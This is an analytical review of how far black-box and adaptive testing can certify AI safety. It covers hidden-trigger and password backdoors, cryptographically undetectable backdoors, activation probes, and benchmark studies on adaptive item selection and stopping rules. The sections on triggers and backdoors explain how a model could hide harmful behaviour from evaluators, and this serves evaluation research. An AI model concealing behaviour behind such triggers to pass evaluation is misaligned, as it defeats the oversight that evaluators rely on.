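*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies models whose deployment inputs differ from their test inputs. Each model has an internal yes/no variable that switches on for trigger inputs, and on all other inputs it responds exactly like a safe model. Triggers make up at most a share ε of test inputs but at least a share δ of deployment inputs, and they raise the model's expected loss by L. One example is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow but whose owner lives where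 it snows on nearly every trip.

The evaluator wants to estimate the expected loss in use. If the evaluator can only draw m random inputs from the test distribution, Srivastava proves that for some model the expected error is at least

(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m.

1. A safe and an unsafe model can respond differently only to a trigger input. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, the sample contains none, and both models give the same m responses.
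2. Their expected losses in use differ by at least δL. Whatever estimate the evaluator reports for a given transcript, its errors for the two models add up to at least δL.
3. If the two models are equally likely, the average error in these cases is therefore at least δL/2. Srivastava's own argument is slightly looser, which is why the formula has a 4.

The second theorem covers adaptive evaluators, who may query any input they like. Srivastava scatters the triggers over all inputs with a random hash function, so that each new query hits one with probability ε whatever the earlier responses were. The expected error for some model is then at least

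(εL/4) · (1 − mε).

The second theorem's bound, which covers adaptive testing, is much smaller than the first's, so the two theorems don't show that adaptive testing is worthless against hidden triggers. With ε = 0.001, δ = 0.5, L = 1 and 100 queries, the first bound is about 0.11 and the second about 0.0002. Scattered triggers are on average as rare in use as in tests, so the unsafe model's expected loss is only 0.001 higher than the safe model's. An evaluator who ran no tests and always reported the safe model's loss would be off by no more than 0.001 on average. For m queries, the adaptive bound never exceeds L/(16m), whatever ε is, which is about 0.0006 for 100 queries. Srivastava acknowledges that this construction can't produce triggers that are much more common in use than in tests.

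The first theorem applies to evaluators who can't choose their inputs, so the 500-fold difference between the bounds doesn't measure a gain from adaptation either. An evaluator who can write new tests and knows that some customers drive in snow can put ten snow scenes into a fixed battery and expose the faulty car. The evaluator needs to know how people will use the system, but can learn this before seeing any of its responses.

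### A secret that the evaluator lacks

Srivastava uses cryptography to obtain a large error against adaptive evaluators. Each input is a pair of n-bit strings, x and π, and the model misbehaves if f(π) = x, where f is a function hidden inside the model. This is a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. When the model is deployed, somebody with the key computes a matching π for every x, so every input is a trigger and δ = 1. A random pair is a trigger with probability only 2^(−n), and an evaluator without the key can't construct a matching π from x.

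The evaluator must also be unable to compute f. Otherwise, it could pick any π, compute x = f(π) and have a trigger. Srivastava states this condition, but the proof does not account for pairs that an evaluator could guess. In the basic form of RSA, for example, 1 encrypts to 1 under every key, so the pair (1, 1) would always be a trigger.

A plain password avoids this problem and needs no cryptographic assumption. Suppose a model misbehaves only if the prompt contains a random 128-bit string that its maker gave to certain users. A million billion guesses would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ of finding the string, and each wrong guess rules out only the string guessed. Black-box testing therefore has almost no chance of finding the trigger, whether or not it is adaptive. The error is large if the people with the password use it often.

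So the pessimistic reading is right for secret triggers, but someone has to build the secret into the model and share it. The argument therefore applies to sabotage and deliberate concealment, but not to a car that handles snow badly, because no one has hidden that condition from the evaluator.

### Simple programs with hidden failures

One might hope that a simple system could not hide its failures so well. Wu and colleagues prove that it can, using Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates. In their setting, the circuit takes n bits and returns 1 for every input on which the model fails. The evaluator wants to count the failing inputs to within ±M, with a probability of at least 2/3, for every circuit up to a certain size. No evaluator can do this with T queries if

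T · (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2),

even with adaptive or random choices. The theorem already applies to circuits whose number of gates is a constant multiple of n. With 40-bit inputs, of which there are about 1.1 trillion, and M = 1,000, even 137 million queries are not enough.

The proof considers a model that either never fails or fails on 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, starting at a random place. As long as every test passes, the evaluator follows a list of T queries that doesn't depend on where the failures are. This list includes a failing input with probability at most about T(2M + 1)/2^n, which is at most 1/4. Otherwise the evaluator sees the same transcript in both cases, and no estimate is within M of both 0 and 2M + 1. If the two cases are equally likely, the evaluator is wrong with probability at least ¾ · ½ = 3/8, which is more than the 1/3 allowed.

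The failing circuit only compares its input with two numbers. In the example, both ends of the interval fit in 80 bits, yet 137 million queries can't reliably reveal whether the interval exists. As before, if a share ε of inputs fails, the theorem rules out evaluations with up to about 1/(4ε) queries. A fixed battery can determine whether the interval exists with about 550 million queries by testing every 2,001st input, so adaptive choice could reduce the number of queries by at most a factor of four.

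Wu and colleagues also describe a class of models for which a few tests do certify correctness, because no model in the class can be wrong on only a few inputs. Each model computes a parity function, which is whether the number of 1s among certain chosen bits is odd. If the model computes a different parity function from the correct one, the two disagree on exactly half of all inputs, and five random tests expose the mistake with 97% probability.

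### Failures that cluster

A common objection to these proofs is that real failures aren't scattered at random. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) reviews several studies of numerical programs in which failing inputs tended to be next to each other. In one of these studies, on control functions for nuclear reactors, almost every fault produced a single connected region of failures.

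Adaptive random testing uses this pattern. The tester generates several random candidates and runs the one farthest from all earlier tests, since a passed test suggests that its neighbours would pass too. On 12 numerical programs with planted errors, the method usually needed 30–50% fewer tests than random testing to reach the first failure. The basic method chooses each test by the positions of earlier tests, not their results, so a tester could generate the whole list in advance and run it as a fixed battery.

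Clustering can't reduce the number of tests much further. In *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (2008), Chen and Merkel proved that no strategy can more than halve the average number of tests that random testing needs to find the first failure, even if the tester knows the size, shape and orientation of the failing region but not its location. The best strategy is a regular grid of tests, in any order. For a region covering 0.1% of the inputs, the grid reduces the average from 1,000 tests to about 500. Wu and colleagues' failing interval is also a cluster, and testing still could not find it.

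So the clustering of failures doesn't favour adaptive evaluation until the evaluator has found one. To show an advantage before then, an evaluator would need evidence that responses change visibly as inputs approach the failing region. Evidence that failing regions are large would also counter the proofs, but it would support using a fixed battery just as much.

Applying the objection to language models also requires a measure of distance between prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest that two inputs are close if they are likely to fail together. For non-numeric inputs, they propose sorting each input into categories that affect the program's behaviour and counting the categories in which two inputs differ. An evaluator could sort prompts by language, topic and length, but a prompt with the right password and one with a wrong password would fall into the same categories.

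### Signals short of a failure

A prompt that gets a harmless response can still produce a harmful one when sampled again. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour. Many prompts that the model almost always refuses still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer.

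The highest elicitation probability in a sample rises in a fairly regular way as the sample grows. Suppose it is 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the forecast is about 0.2% for 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit this kind of trend to the ten highest values in the sample.

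They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and they were too low 34% of the time. The prompts came from a random draw, so an evaluator can get this benefit from a fixed battery. (Adaptive searches can also use such signals to choose the next prompt.)

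For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the elicitation probability from the probabilities that the model assigned to each token of a harmful answer. With only black-box access, an evaluator would have to sample a prompt about a million times, on average, to see a behaviour with a probability of 10⁻⁶, so an evaluation that uses fewer prompts doesn't always need fewer queries.

The forecasts also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use, and that the trend continues beyond the sample. A password trigger breaks the trend. Without the password, the model may behave exactly like a safe one on every prompt, in which case the sample contains nothing to extrapolate from. Partial signals therefore help only with behaviours that also appear, at least faintly, without their trigger. An evaluator could look for such signs in models with known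 triggers, but would still need a reason to expect them when the trigger is unknown.

### Worst cases and trained models

The theorems show that certain models would defeat any evaluator, but not that training produces such models. Srivastava says the bounds don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. Wu and colleagues expect similar results to hold for neural networks and transformers, but prove theirs only for circuits.

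This is a fair objection to treating the bounds as forecasts. To turn it into a guarantee, an evaluator would have to show that the model belongs to a class, like the parity functions, in which failures can't stay isolated. A general appeal to simplicity is not enough, since the failing circuit is also simple. The evaluator would also have to rule out tampering, because someone can train a trigger into a model that would never have developed one by itself.

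### Access to the model's internals

The proofs above assume black-box access. An evaluator who can inspect the model's weights or activations has more information, but even a complete description of the model doesn't always reveal a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, cite a 2022 result by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir. Under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor so that no efficient method can tell the altered model from the original, even with a full description of the model.

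Christiano and colleagues therefore give the defender the easier task of judging whether a given input is the trigger. In their game, an attacker chooses a clean model that sorts inputs into two classes and then receives a random trigger. The attacker must change the model's answer on the trigger while changing it on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.

The defender can learn the model's normal behaviour from a small random sample, which probably contains none of the altered inputs. It then predicts the answer for the suspicious input and compares it with the model's actual answer. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes the method more reliable. The lowest achievable probability of error is on the order of dε, where d is the VC dimension of the class of possible models. Rarer triggers are therefore easier to catch in this game, although they are harder to find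 by testing.

For neural networks, d generally grows with the number of parameters, so for a model with billions of parameters the guarantee would cover only triggers rarer than about one input in several billion. A random password is easily that rare, but the defence may be infeasible to compute. Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for all circuits of polynomial size, because an attacker can obfuscate the altered circuit. Their defence also needs the suspicious input itself, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to evaluating one before release.

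Srivastava offers a different bound, for an evaluator with a probe that reads the model's activations and guesses whether the trigger variable is on. Let γ be the share of triggers the probe recognises, plus the share of other inputs it correctly clears, minus 1. According to the theorem, an evaluator can estimate the expected loss in use to within r, with a failure chance of at most η, from

(18/(γ²r²)) · ln(12/η)

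samples from actual use and as many from the test distribution. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, γ is 0.8, and r = η = 0.05 gives about 61,700 samples of each kind.

An evaluator who has samples from actual use and can score the model's responses to them can match this bound's accuracy without the probe, using 738 random samples, as for a benchmark's average score. The proof also makes an error when it corrects for the probe's mistakes, so the stated number of samples is unreliable. With the 90% probe, the correction is right only if half of the inputs are triggers. If 0.1% of the test inputs are triggers, and the loss is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere, the formula estimates the loss on triggers as about 0.01 instead of 1.

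A probe can still be useful when the evaluator can't easily score the responses, or when a trigger changes the activations before it changes the output. But it works only on inputs that the evaluator runs, so it can't detect a password that nobody enters. The evaluator can measure the probe's accuracy only on known triggers, and would have to show that it detects unknown ones equally well. For example, some detection methods assume that trigger inputs form a separate cluster in the model's activations, but Srivastava notes that the scattered triggers in the adaptive theorem don't.

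## Studies on recorded benchmark answers

Proofs can establish how much adaptive choice gains for a stated class of systems, but not whether real models belong to that class. To measure the gain on real models, researchers record many models' answers to every item of a benchmark, then use the recordings to simulate short tests. When a testing method picks an item for a model, the researchers look up the model's recorded answer. Because they also have the complete results, they can check how closely each short test reproduces the full score or ranking.

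Replays take little compute, but they leave out part of what adaptive evaluators do. A method can choose only among recorded items, so it cannot read a response and write a new prompt based on it. Replays also treat the full benchmark's results as the truth, so a short test that reproduces them perfectly still misses whatever the benchmark misses. If no item contains the trigger for a behavior, no order of the items will expose that behavior. A recording with one answer per item also can't show how much a model's answers vary from run to run.

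### How much one answer reveals

Adaptive tests for language models usually rely on item response theory. Researchers first estimate item parameters, such as difficulty and discrimination, from the results of earlier models, a step called calibration. They then rate each item by its Fisher information, which measures how much one response narrows the estimate of a model's ability. In the one-parameter model, with a discrimination of 1 for every item and no guessing, the information is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of passing the item. It is highest when the language model has an even chance of passing, because a predictable result adds little.

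| Distance between ability and difficulty | Chance of passing (easier item) | Information per item | Items for a standard error of 0.316 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 40 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 51 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 96 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 222 |

An adaptive test uses these values as follows.

1. Start with a guess at the ability, usually the average of the calibration group, and give the item with the most information there.
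2. Update the estimate of the ability after the response.
3. Give the unused item with the most information at the new estimate.
4. Repeat until the test reaches a set length or the standard error falls to a target.

A fixed test of medium difficulty does almost as well as a perfectly matched test for models near the middle of the range. For a model one unit from the middle, it needs 51 items to do what a perfectly matched test does with 40. If abilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the fixed test collects on average 83% of the information that perfect matching would give. With a standard deviation of 2, the share falls to 61%, and the weakest and strongest models lose the most. An adaptive test also falls short of perfect matching, because it chooses its first items using a poor estimate of the model's ability.

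An item's discrimination also affects how much information it gives. An item with a discrimination of 2 gives 1 unit of information at matched ability, 0.42 one unit away and 0.07 two units away. A highly discriminating item that is one unit off therefore gives more information than an ordinary item that matches exactly. An evaluator can use earlier models' results to identify highly discriminating items before testing a new model, so a fixed subset can also achieve this part of the gain. But these items lose information faster with distance, which makes matching more valuable.

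A fair evaluation of adaptive item selection therefore compares it with a carefully selected fixed subset of the same length. Headline savings are usually relative to the full benchmark instead. An adaptive test that uses 37 of 2,815 items leaves out 98.7% of them, but so does a random draw of 37 items.

### Gains from scoring and gains from choosing

Adaptive tests also differ from ordinary benchmarks in how they score answers, and an evaluator can use the same scoring on a fixed battery. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of scoring separately from the effect of choosing questions adaptively. They tested 61 to 94 saved training checkpoints from each of six language models on six benchmarks. They calibrated with the public results of 102 other models. They checked how well a checkpoint's rank on one benchmark predicted its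 rank on another that targets the same ability. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual rank, so lower is better.

| Items per benchmark | Random items, plain accuracy | Random items, ability score | Adaptive items, ability score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

With 100 items, the change in scoring improves the prediction by 6.3 ranks, and choosing items adaptively improves it by another 1.9. With 500 items, adaptive choice adds almost nothing.

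Adaptive choice did much more to smooth the training curves. Hofmann and colleagues added up the sizes of the score changes between neighbouring checkpoints and divided the total by the overall change from first to last. With 100 items, the result was 19.8 for plain accuracy, 17.8 for ability scores from random items and 6.1 for the adaptive test. Adaptive testing suits a training run because the model starts out close to guessing and ends up capable, so no single level of difficulty fits the whole run. However, neighbouring checkpoints have similar abilities, so an evaluator could use each checkpoint's result to choose a new fixed battery of suitable difficulty for the next, which none of the baselines did.

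The adaptive tests also contained fewer mislabelled questions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, a 100-item adaptive test had 0.01 on average, compared with 0.75 for a random test of the same length. The selection rule rarely chooses such questions because they do little to separate strong models from weak ones. A fixed subset chosen for items that separate models well should also exclude most of them, but the study compared adaptive tests only with random ones.

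Ability scores also ranked models more consistently than plain accuracy in a study with a larger pool of models. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) calibrated their system, ATLAS, on between 3,467 and 4,680 models for each of five benchmarks. They split WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, into random halves and ranked the models on each half. The two rankings correlated at 0.981 when based on ability scores and 0.943 when based on plain accuracy. Each score used every item in its half, so adaptive item selection did not contribute to the improvement.

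The choice of statistical model can also make the scores less accurate. On ARC, a set of science questions, ATLAS predicts an AI model's accuracy on the full set with an average error of 3.2 percentage points. When Li and colleagues removed the guessing factor from the statistical model, the error rose to 6.8 points, even though the tests grew from 89 to 135 items.

### Comparisons with fixed subsets

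Hofmann and colleagues compared their method with metabench, a fixed subset averaging 143 informative items per benchmark. With equal numbers of items, choosing them adaptively made practically no difference to rank distance, which was 8.6 for the adaptive test and 8.7 for metabench. The adaptive test again produced much smoother training curves, at 5.5 compared with 17.9 for metabench. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, since metabench uses its own method. tinyBenchmarks, another fixed subset with its own scoring, produced rougher curves than plain accuracy on the same number of random items.

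Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, compared adaptive, fixed and random item selection at the same cost on tasks such as summarising and translating, where each answer is scored between 0 and 1 instead of pass or fail. Their version of item response theory keeps the S-shaped curve for the expected score μ and assumes normally distributed errors with variance k · μ(1 − μ), where k measures how noisy the scores are. The errors are therefore largest for middling scores, as with pass/fail results, and the evaluator can select items in the same way as for those results.

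Balkır and colleagues studied 21 models and nine combinations of a dataset and a scoring method. In each trial, they used 17 models for calibration and ranked the other four, with a budget equivalent to about 20 items per model. They chose the items adaptively, at random, or as a fixed subset of those whose scores had best tracked the calibration models' overall scores. They then compared each ranking with the one from the full dataset using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if all pairs of models are in the same order and −1 if all are reversed. The average τ was 0.75 for the adaptive method, 0.71 for the fixed subset and 0.62 for random items.

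If there were no ties, these values mean the three methods put about 88%, 86% and 81% of pairs in the right order. The adaptive method and the fixed subset each came first on four of the nine combinations. Their difference of 0.04 is small compared with the variation between trials, which had standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.45 across the two methods. The difference may not come from the choice of items, because the adaptive method scored its answers by ability and the fixed subset used a simple mean.

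ATLAS and its baselines used tests of different lengths, which makes the results harder to interpret. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, in predicting a model's accuracy on the full benchmark, for the version of ATLAS with the strictest stopping rule. The last column scales the error of 100 random items to the length of the adaptive test, assuming that error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items.

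| Benchmark | Adaptive items | Adaptive error | Error of 100 random items | Random error at equal length (estimate) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| ARC | 89 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

By this estimate, adaptive choice helps on three benchmarks, makes little difference on ARC and does worse on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The scaling probably makes ATLAS look better than it is, because errors from a poorly fitting statistical model don't grow when the test gets shorter.

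ATLAS does better at reproducing the ability score from the full benchmark. Its error on this score is lower than that of 100 random items on four benchmarks and the same on GSM8K, and it uses fewer items on all five. But this reference score is calculated from the same item values that ATLAS uses to choose its questions. The method is less useful to evaluators who want to report the percentage of correct answers than to those who accept ability as the measure.

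#### A medical test bank

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used a bank of 2,815 questions from a Chinese examination for medical students. The item values came from the answers of more than 40,000 students. The questions are not public, which reduces the risk that models trained on them. They gave 38 language models both the full bank and a separate adaptive test that stopped at a standard error of 0.3. The adaptive tests used 37 items on average, and their ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank.

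A simulation gives this study's clearest measurement of adaptive choice. Simulated test-takers needed an average of 58 items with adaptive choice and 89 with random choice to reach a standard error of 0.316. Because both versions stopped at the same precision, the reduction of about a third comes from how the items were chosen. The simulated abilities were spread evenly from −3.5 to 3.5, a wide range that favours adaptive choice. But the item difficulties have a standard deviation of only 0.20, which leaves an adaptive test few easy or hard items to choose from. Among the real models, o1 had the highest ability and needed 73 items, about twice the average.

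For the real models, Zheng and colleagues compared the adaptive tests with random ones of the same length. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.150 with adaptive choice and 0.174 with random choice. They averaged the random estimates over 100 runs per model, which removes most of the chance error of a single random test. The remaining error is mainly a pull towards the average ability, which the scoring method causes when a test contains little information. They did not test a selected fixed subset, so we can't tell from the study whether adaptive choice would beat one.

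Zheng and colleagues also report that the adaptive tests ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank. With standard errors of 0.3, such a perfect match is extremely unlikely. Neighbouring models are 0.08 apart on average, and estimates with errors that large put such a pair in the right order only about 58% of the time. Some ability estimates also fit the answers poorly. One version of Qwen2.5 passed 62.5% of its adaptive items and received an ability of −0.24, while a larger one passed 43.5% and received −0.10. The perfect ranking and the correlation both need checking against the raw responses.

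### What stopping early saves

A stopping rule can shorten a test however the items are chosen, even from a shuffled list, so the shorter test isn't evidence in favour of adaptive choice. Abraham Wald developed the classic version, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. An evaluator could use it to decide whether a model passes 80% of items or only 70%.

1. Draw random items one at a time and keep a running ratio that starts at 1.
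2. After a pass, multiply it by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. After a fail, multiply it by 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67.
3. Report 80% if the ratio reaches 19, and 70% if it falls to 1/19.

Either mistake then has a probability of about 5%. The test takes about 103 items on average if the true rate is 80% and 94 if it is 70%, while a fixed-length test needs about 200. The average falls to about 28 if the true rate is 95%. It rises to about 160 if the true rate is 75%, and single runs can take longer than the fixed-length test. The earlier rule of stopping when passes and failures differ by eight is the same test for pass rates of 60% and 40%.

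The evaluator can check the ratio after every item without raising the risk of error. If the true rate is 70%, the next item multiplies the ratio on average by 0.7 · (0.8/0.7) + 0.3 · (0.2/0.3) = 1. A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 19 chance of ever reaching 19.

Ordinary significance tests and confidence intervals don't have this protection, because their stated error rates hold only when the number of items is set in advance. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good models at ten evenly spaced points, each time with a test that has a 5% false-alarm rate, and stops at the first significant difference. The evaluator will report a difference that doesn't exist about 19% of the time. As the number of tests grows without limit, this probability approaches 100%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% equally among the ten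 planned tests, giving each a 0.5% false-alarm rate, but this makes real differences harder to detect.

#### Ranges that stay valid

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, apply Wald's idea to a benchmark's average score. In this preliminary paper from July, they build a confidence sequence, a range that the evaluator updates after every item. With 95% probability, the range contains the true average at every step, so the evaluator can stop whenever the range is narrow enough.

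The method keeps a running bet against every possible average m from 0 to 1. Each bet starts with a stake of 1, and its rules prevent the stake from growing on average if m is the true value. The evaluator discards m once the stake reaches 20. By the same argument as for Wald's ratio, the probability of ever discarding the true average is at most 1 in 20. Earlier models' results help the evaluator predict which items the new model will pass, and so choose better bets and items. If the predictions are wrong, the range of remaining averages shrinks more slowly but is still valid.

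Hsu and Shekhar tested several adaptive rules for choosing the next item on synthetic data. The experiment whose size they report used 500 questions. No rule was best everywhere, and drawing items uniformly at random was always competitive and sometimes reached the target width sooner, even when the method was given the true chance of passing each item. One reason is that an adaptive rule gives some items a very small chance of selection. An answer to such an item must then count for many others, so the method has to make smaller bets to stay valid. The result agrees with the proofs on averages, where adaptive choice has little to gain, but tests on recorded answers from real models would be more informative.

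#### Stopping rules in the adaptive tests

Most of the adaptive tests based on item response theory stop when the estimated standard error is small enough. This is less risky than stopping at a significant difference, because the standard error depends mainly on the number of items and how well they match the model, not on which conclusion the answers support. The number of items needed can still vary a lot. With such a rule, Hofmann and colleagues needed around 20 HellaSwag items for one model early in its training and over 80 midway through.

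But the estimated standard error can be too small if the statistical model fits badly. A standard error of 0.1 implies an average error of about 0.08. ATLAS with this target had an average error of 0.157 on HellaSwag, 0.155 on WinoGrande and 0.150 on GSM8K. The error is larger partly because Li and colleagues calculated the reference abilities by a different method. When the same method is used for both the estimates and the reference abilities, the error falls to 0.087 on HellaSwag, but only to 0.136 on WinoGrande and 0.138 on GSM8K. Models that reached the 500-item limit before meeting the target may account for some of the remaining excess.

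A strict target also saves few questions when the bank is small. With a target of 0.1, ATLAS gave every model all 77 of the college chemistry questions from MMLU. With a target of 0.3, it used about 18, and the average error rose from 0.029 to 0.116.

Balkır and colleagues stop testing two neighbouring models in a ranking once they are 95% confident which is better. They check this after every item without correcting for the repeated checks. Even so, 99% of the pairs the method confidently ordered were in the right order. It called 51% of pairs ties, compared with 26% on the full data, so much of the accuracy comes from leaving close pairs undecided. The researchers also warn that the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of pairs, to about 18% for five equally good models.

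To measure the saving, they compared this method with one that gives every model as many items as the most-tested model received. Their method used 32% fewer items, and its τ was 0.75, compared with 0.78 for the other method. But at this budget, the money usually ran out before the stopping rule would have ended the test, so the saving comes mainly from giving fewer items to models that were clearly separated or expensive to run.

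### Models unlike those used for calibration

The items that are hard for a new model may differ from those that were hard for the models used in calibration. To test this, Balkır and colleagues calibrated on models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then ranked three other models, one each from Mistral, Qwen and Amazon. The average τ was 0.76 for the adaptive method, 0.63 for the fixed subset and 0.58 for random items. The fixed subset ranked the models perfectly on five of the nine combinations, but mostly in reverse on both versions of TruthfulQA. The adaptive method's τ on those two versions was 0.57 and 0.87.

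This is the strongest result in these studies for adaptive choice over a selected fixed subset, but it comes from only three models. They form three pairs, so ordering one pair wrongly reduces τ from 1 to 0.33. The fixed subset's failures on TruthfulQA still matter, because an evaluator could not have detected them from the subset's scores.

Li and colleagues calibrated ATLAS for ARC on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested it on 322 later ones. The average error in predicted accuracy rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points, and it also reached 4.4 points when they left the Mixtral family out of calibration. They report no random baseline for these tests, but the plain average over 89 random items from the same bank, as many as ATLAS used on ARC in the main test, would be off by at most 4.0 points on average, regardless of which models were used for calibration. ATLAS therefore probably lost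 its advantage on this measure when the tested models differed from those used to calibrate it.

Hofmann and colleagues describe another problem, which arises when a new model is stronger than the calibration models. If no calibration model solved an item, its difficulty is known only to be very high, so all such items get the same value. An adaptive test quickly moves the stronger model on to these items, where choosing by difficulty is no better than drawing at random, as with shuffled items. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the calibration regularly with results from new models.

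Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, found the same weakness more generally. They compared 11 methods of predicting a full benchmark score from a few items, across 19 benchmarks. A simple baseline of drawing items at random and fitting a regression to earlier models' results did better than most of the others. When the new model was more accurate than the earlier ones, no existing method consistently beat the plain average over a random sample. The plain average doesn't depend on assumptions about which items the model will pass, so a jump in ability doesn't bias it.

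### Whether adaptive testing should become the norm

Giving a strong model hundreds of easy questions wastes many queries, as Zhuang and colleagues argue in predicting that adaptive testing "will become the new norm in AI model evaluation". But much of the saving over a full benchmark is also available from a random sample, a selected fixed subset, ability scoring or a stopping rule. Hofmann and colleagues' smoother training curves are good evidence for adaptive testing, and choosing questions adaptively adds a large gain there, but on some benchmarks it adds nothing or makes results worse.

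Calibration can require more model answers than the shorter tests save. Balkır and colleagues estimate that their method, including calibration, breaks even with running the full dataset each time after about 70 model evaluations. For ATLAS, Li and colleagues calibrated the ARC test on 3,747 models' answers to 839 items, about 3.1 million in total, which they took from a public leaderboard. A new or private benchmark has no such record. An adaptive test of 89 items saves 750 answers per model, so an evaluator who had to collect the calibration answers would need to test about 4,200 new models to break even. A random sample of 89 items saves as many answers per model, starting with the first, because it needs no calibration.

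Adaptive tests also have to run their items in sequence. Zheng and colleagues' tests took 505 seconds on average, or about 14 seconds per item, whereas an evaluator could send all 37 items of a fixed battery at once. Adaptive tests give different models different items, which Ling and colleagues count as a drawback for reproducing results, but this also means developers can't tune a model to a single short list. In ATLAS, two models' tests typically share between 11% and 24% of their items.

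Adaptive testing therefore makes most sense when many models of very different ability, such as a series of training checkpoints, will take the same stable benchmark. The case for it is weakest when a new model is stronger than all its predecessors. An evaluator can instead get a trustworthy average from a random sample of questions and shorten the test with a valid stopping rule.

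## Experiments that search for failures and planted behaviours

A random sample estimates average performance reliably, but it needs about 3/ε tests for a 95% chance of catching a failure with rate ε. Several groups have tried to find failures sooner by directing tests towards them. A guided search may outperform random sampling because it adapts to earlier responses, sends more queries or uses more information about the system. Most published comparisons do not separate these causes.

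### Rare failures of trained agents

In an early experiment, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (*Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, 2018) tested two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car on randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. Each query was one episode, and the evaluator could choose its starting condition, either the shape of the track or the humanoid's standing posture.

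Their search used records from the agent's own training:

1. During training, record the starting condition of each episode, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed.
2. Fit a neural network that predicts the chance of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training.
3. Draw many starting conditions at random, run the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat with fresh draws until it fails.

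The table shows how many episodes it took on average to find a failure, for the median of five agents of each kind.

| Choice of starting conditions | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Conditions that had caused failures in training | none found | 10,000 |
| Highest predicted risk | 5 | 33 |

The predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure, relative to random testing, by a median factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. A random test with a 95% chance of exposing the humanoid's weakness would have taken more episodes than the agent's whole training. The time saved was smaller because fitting the predictor took 70 minutes. Including that time, the humanoid search was 61 times faster than random testing, which took 77 hours.

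This search is a fixed battery with a stopping rule. The predictor doesn't change in response to the finished agent's results, so the evaluator could list all the starting conditions in advance and stop at the first failure. The search needs fewer tests than random testing because it has access to the training records. The proof that no strategy can reduce the average number of tests to less than half that of random testing doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the tester doesn't know where the failing region lies.

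Adapting the tests to the finished agent would probably have gained little. Some classical methods for rare events concentrate testing on conditions similar to those of earlier failures, but an agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes provides almost no failures to use. Uesato and colleagues expected such a method to need well over 300,000 episodes on the humanoid. The predictor can learn from weaker versions of the agent, which fail far more often, because it only has to learn which conditions are riskier than others, not estimate how often the finished agent fails.

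The approach therefore depends on the weaker versions failing in similar ways to the finished one. Rerunning the exact conditions that had caused failures in training was much less reliable. One of the humanoid agents no longer failed under any of those conditions, although it still failed under others.

### Traffic and altered images

In 2023, Feng and colleagues applied a similar idea to automated vehicles. They trained the surrounding vehicles in a test environment to make the manoeuvres most likely to cause a crash, and reweighted the results to match ordinary traffic. Failures are so rare in driving data that a learning algorithm gets little signal from them. Their method, dense reinforcement learning, therefore removes the uneventful moments from the training data. They reported evaluations between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than evaluation through ordinary driving.

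The surrounding vehicles react to the car during a run, but the evaluator fixes their strategy before the measured runs begin. If one run counts as one query, the test is again a fixed battery, drawn from a better distribution. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) goes further by using dense reinforcement learning to adapt the test environment itself. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as evidence that learned methods can expose a vehicle's failures.

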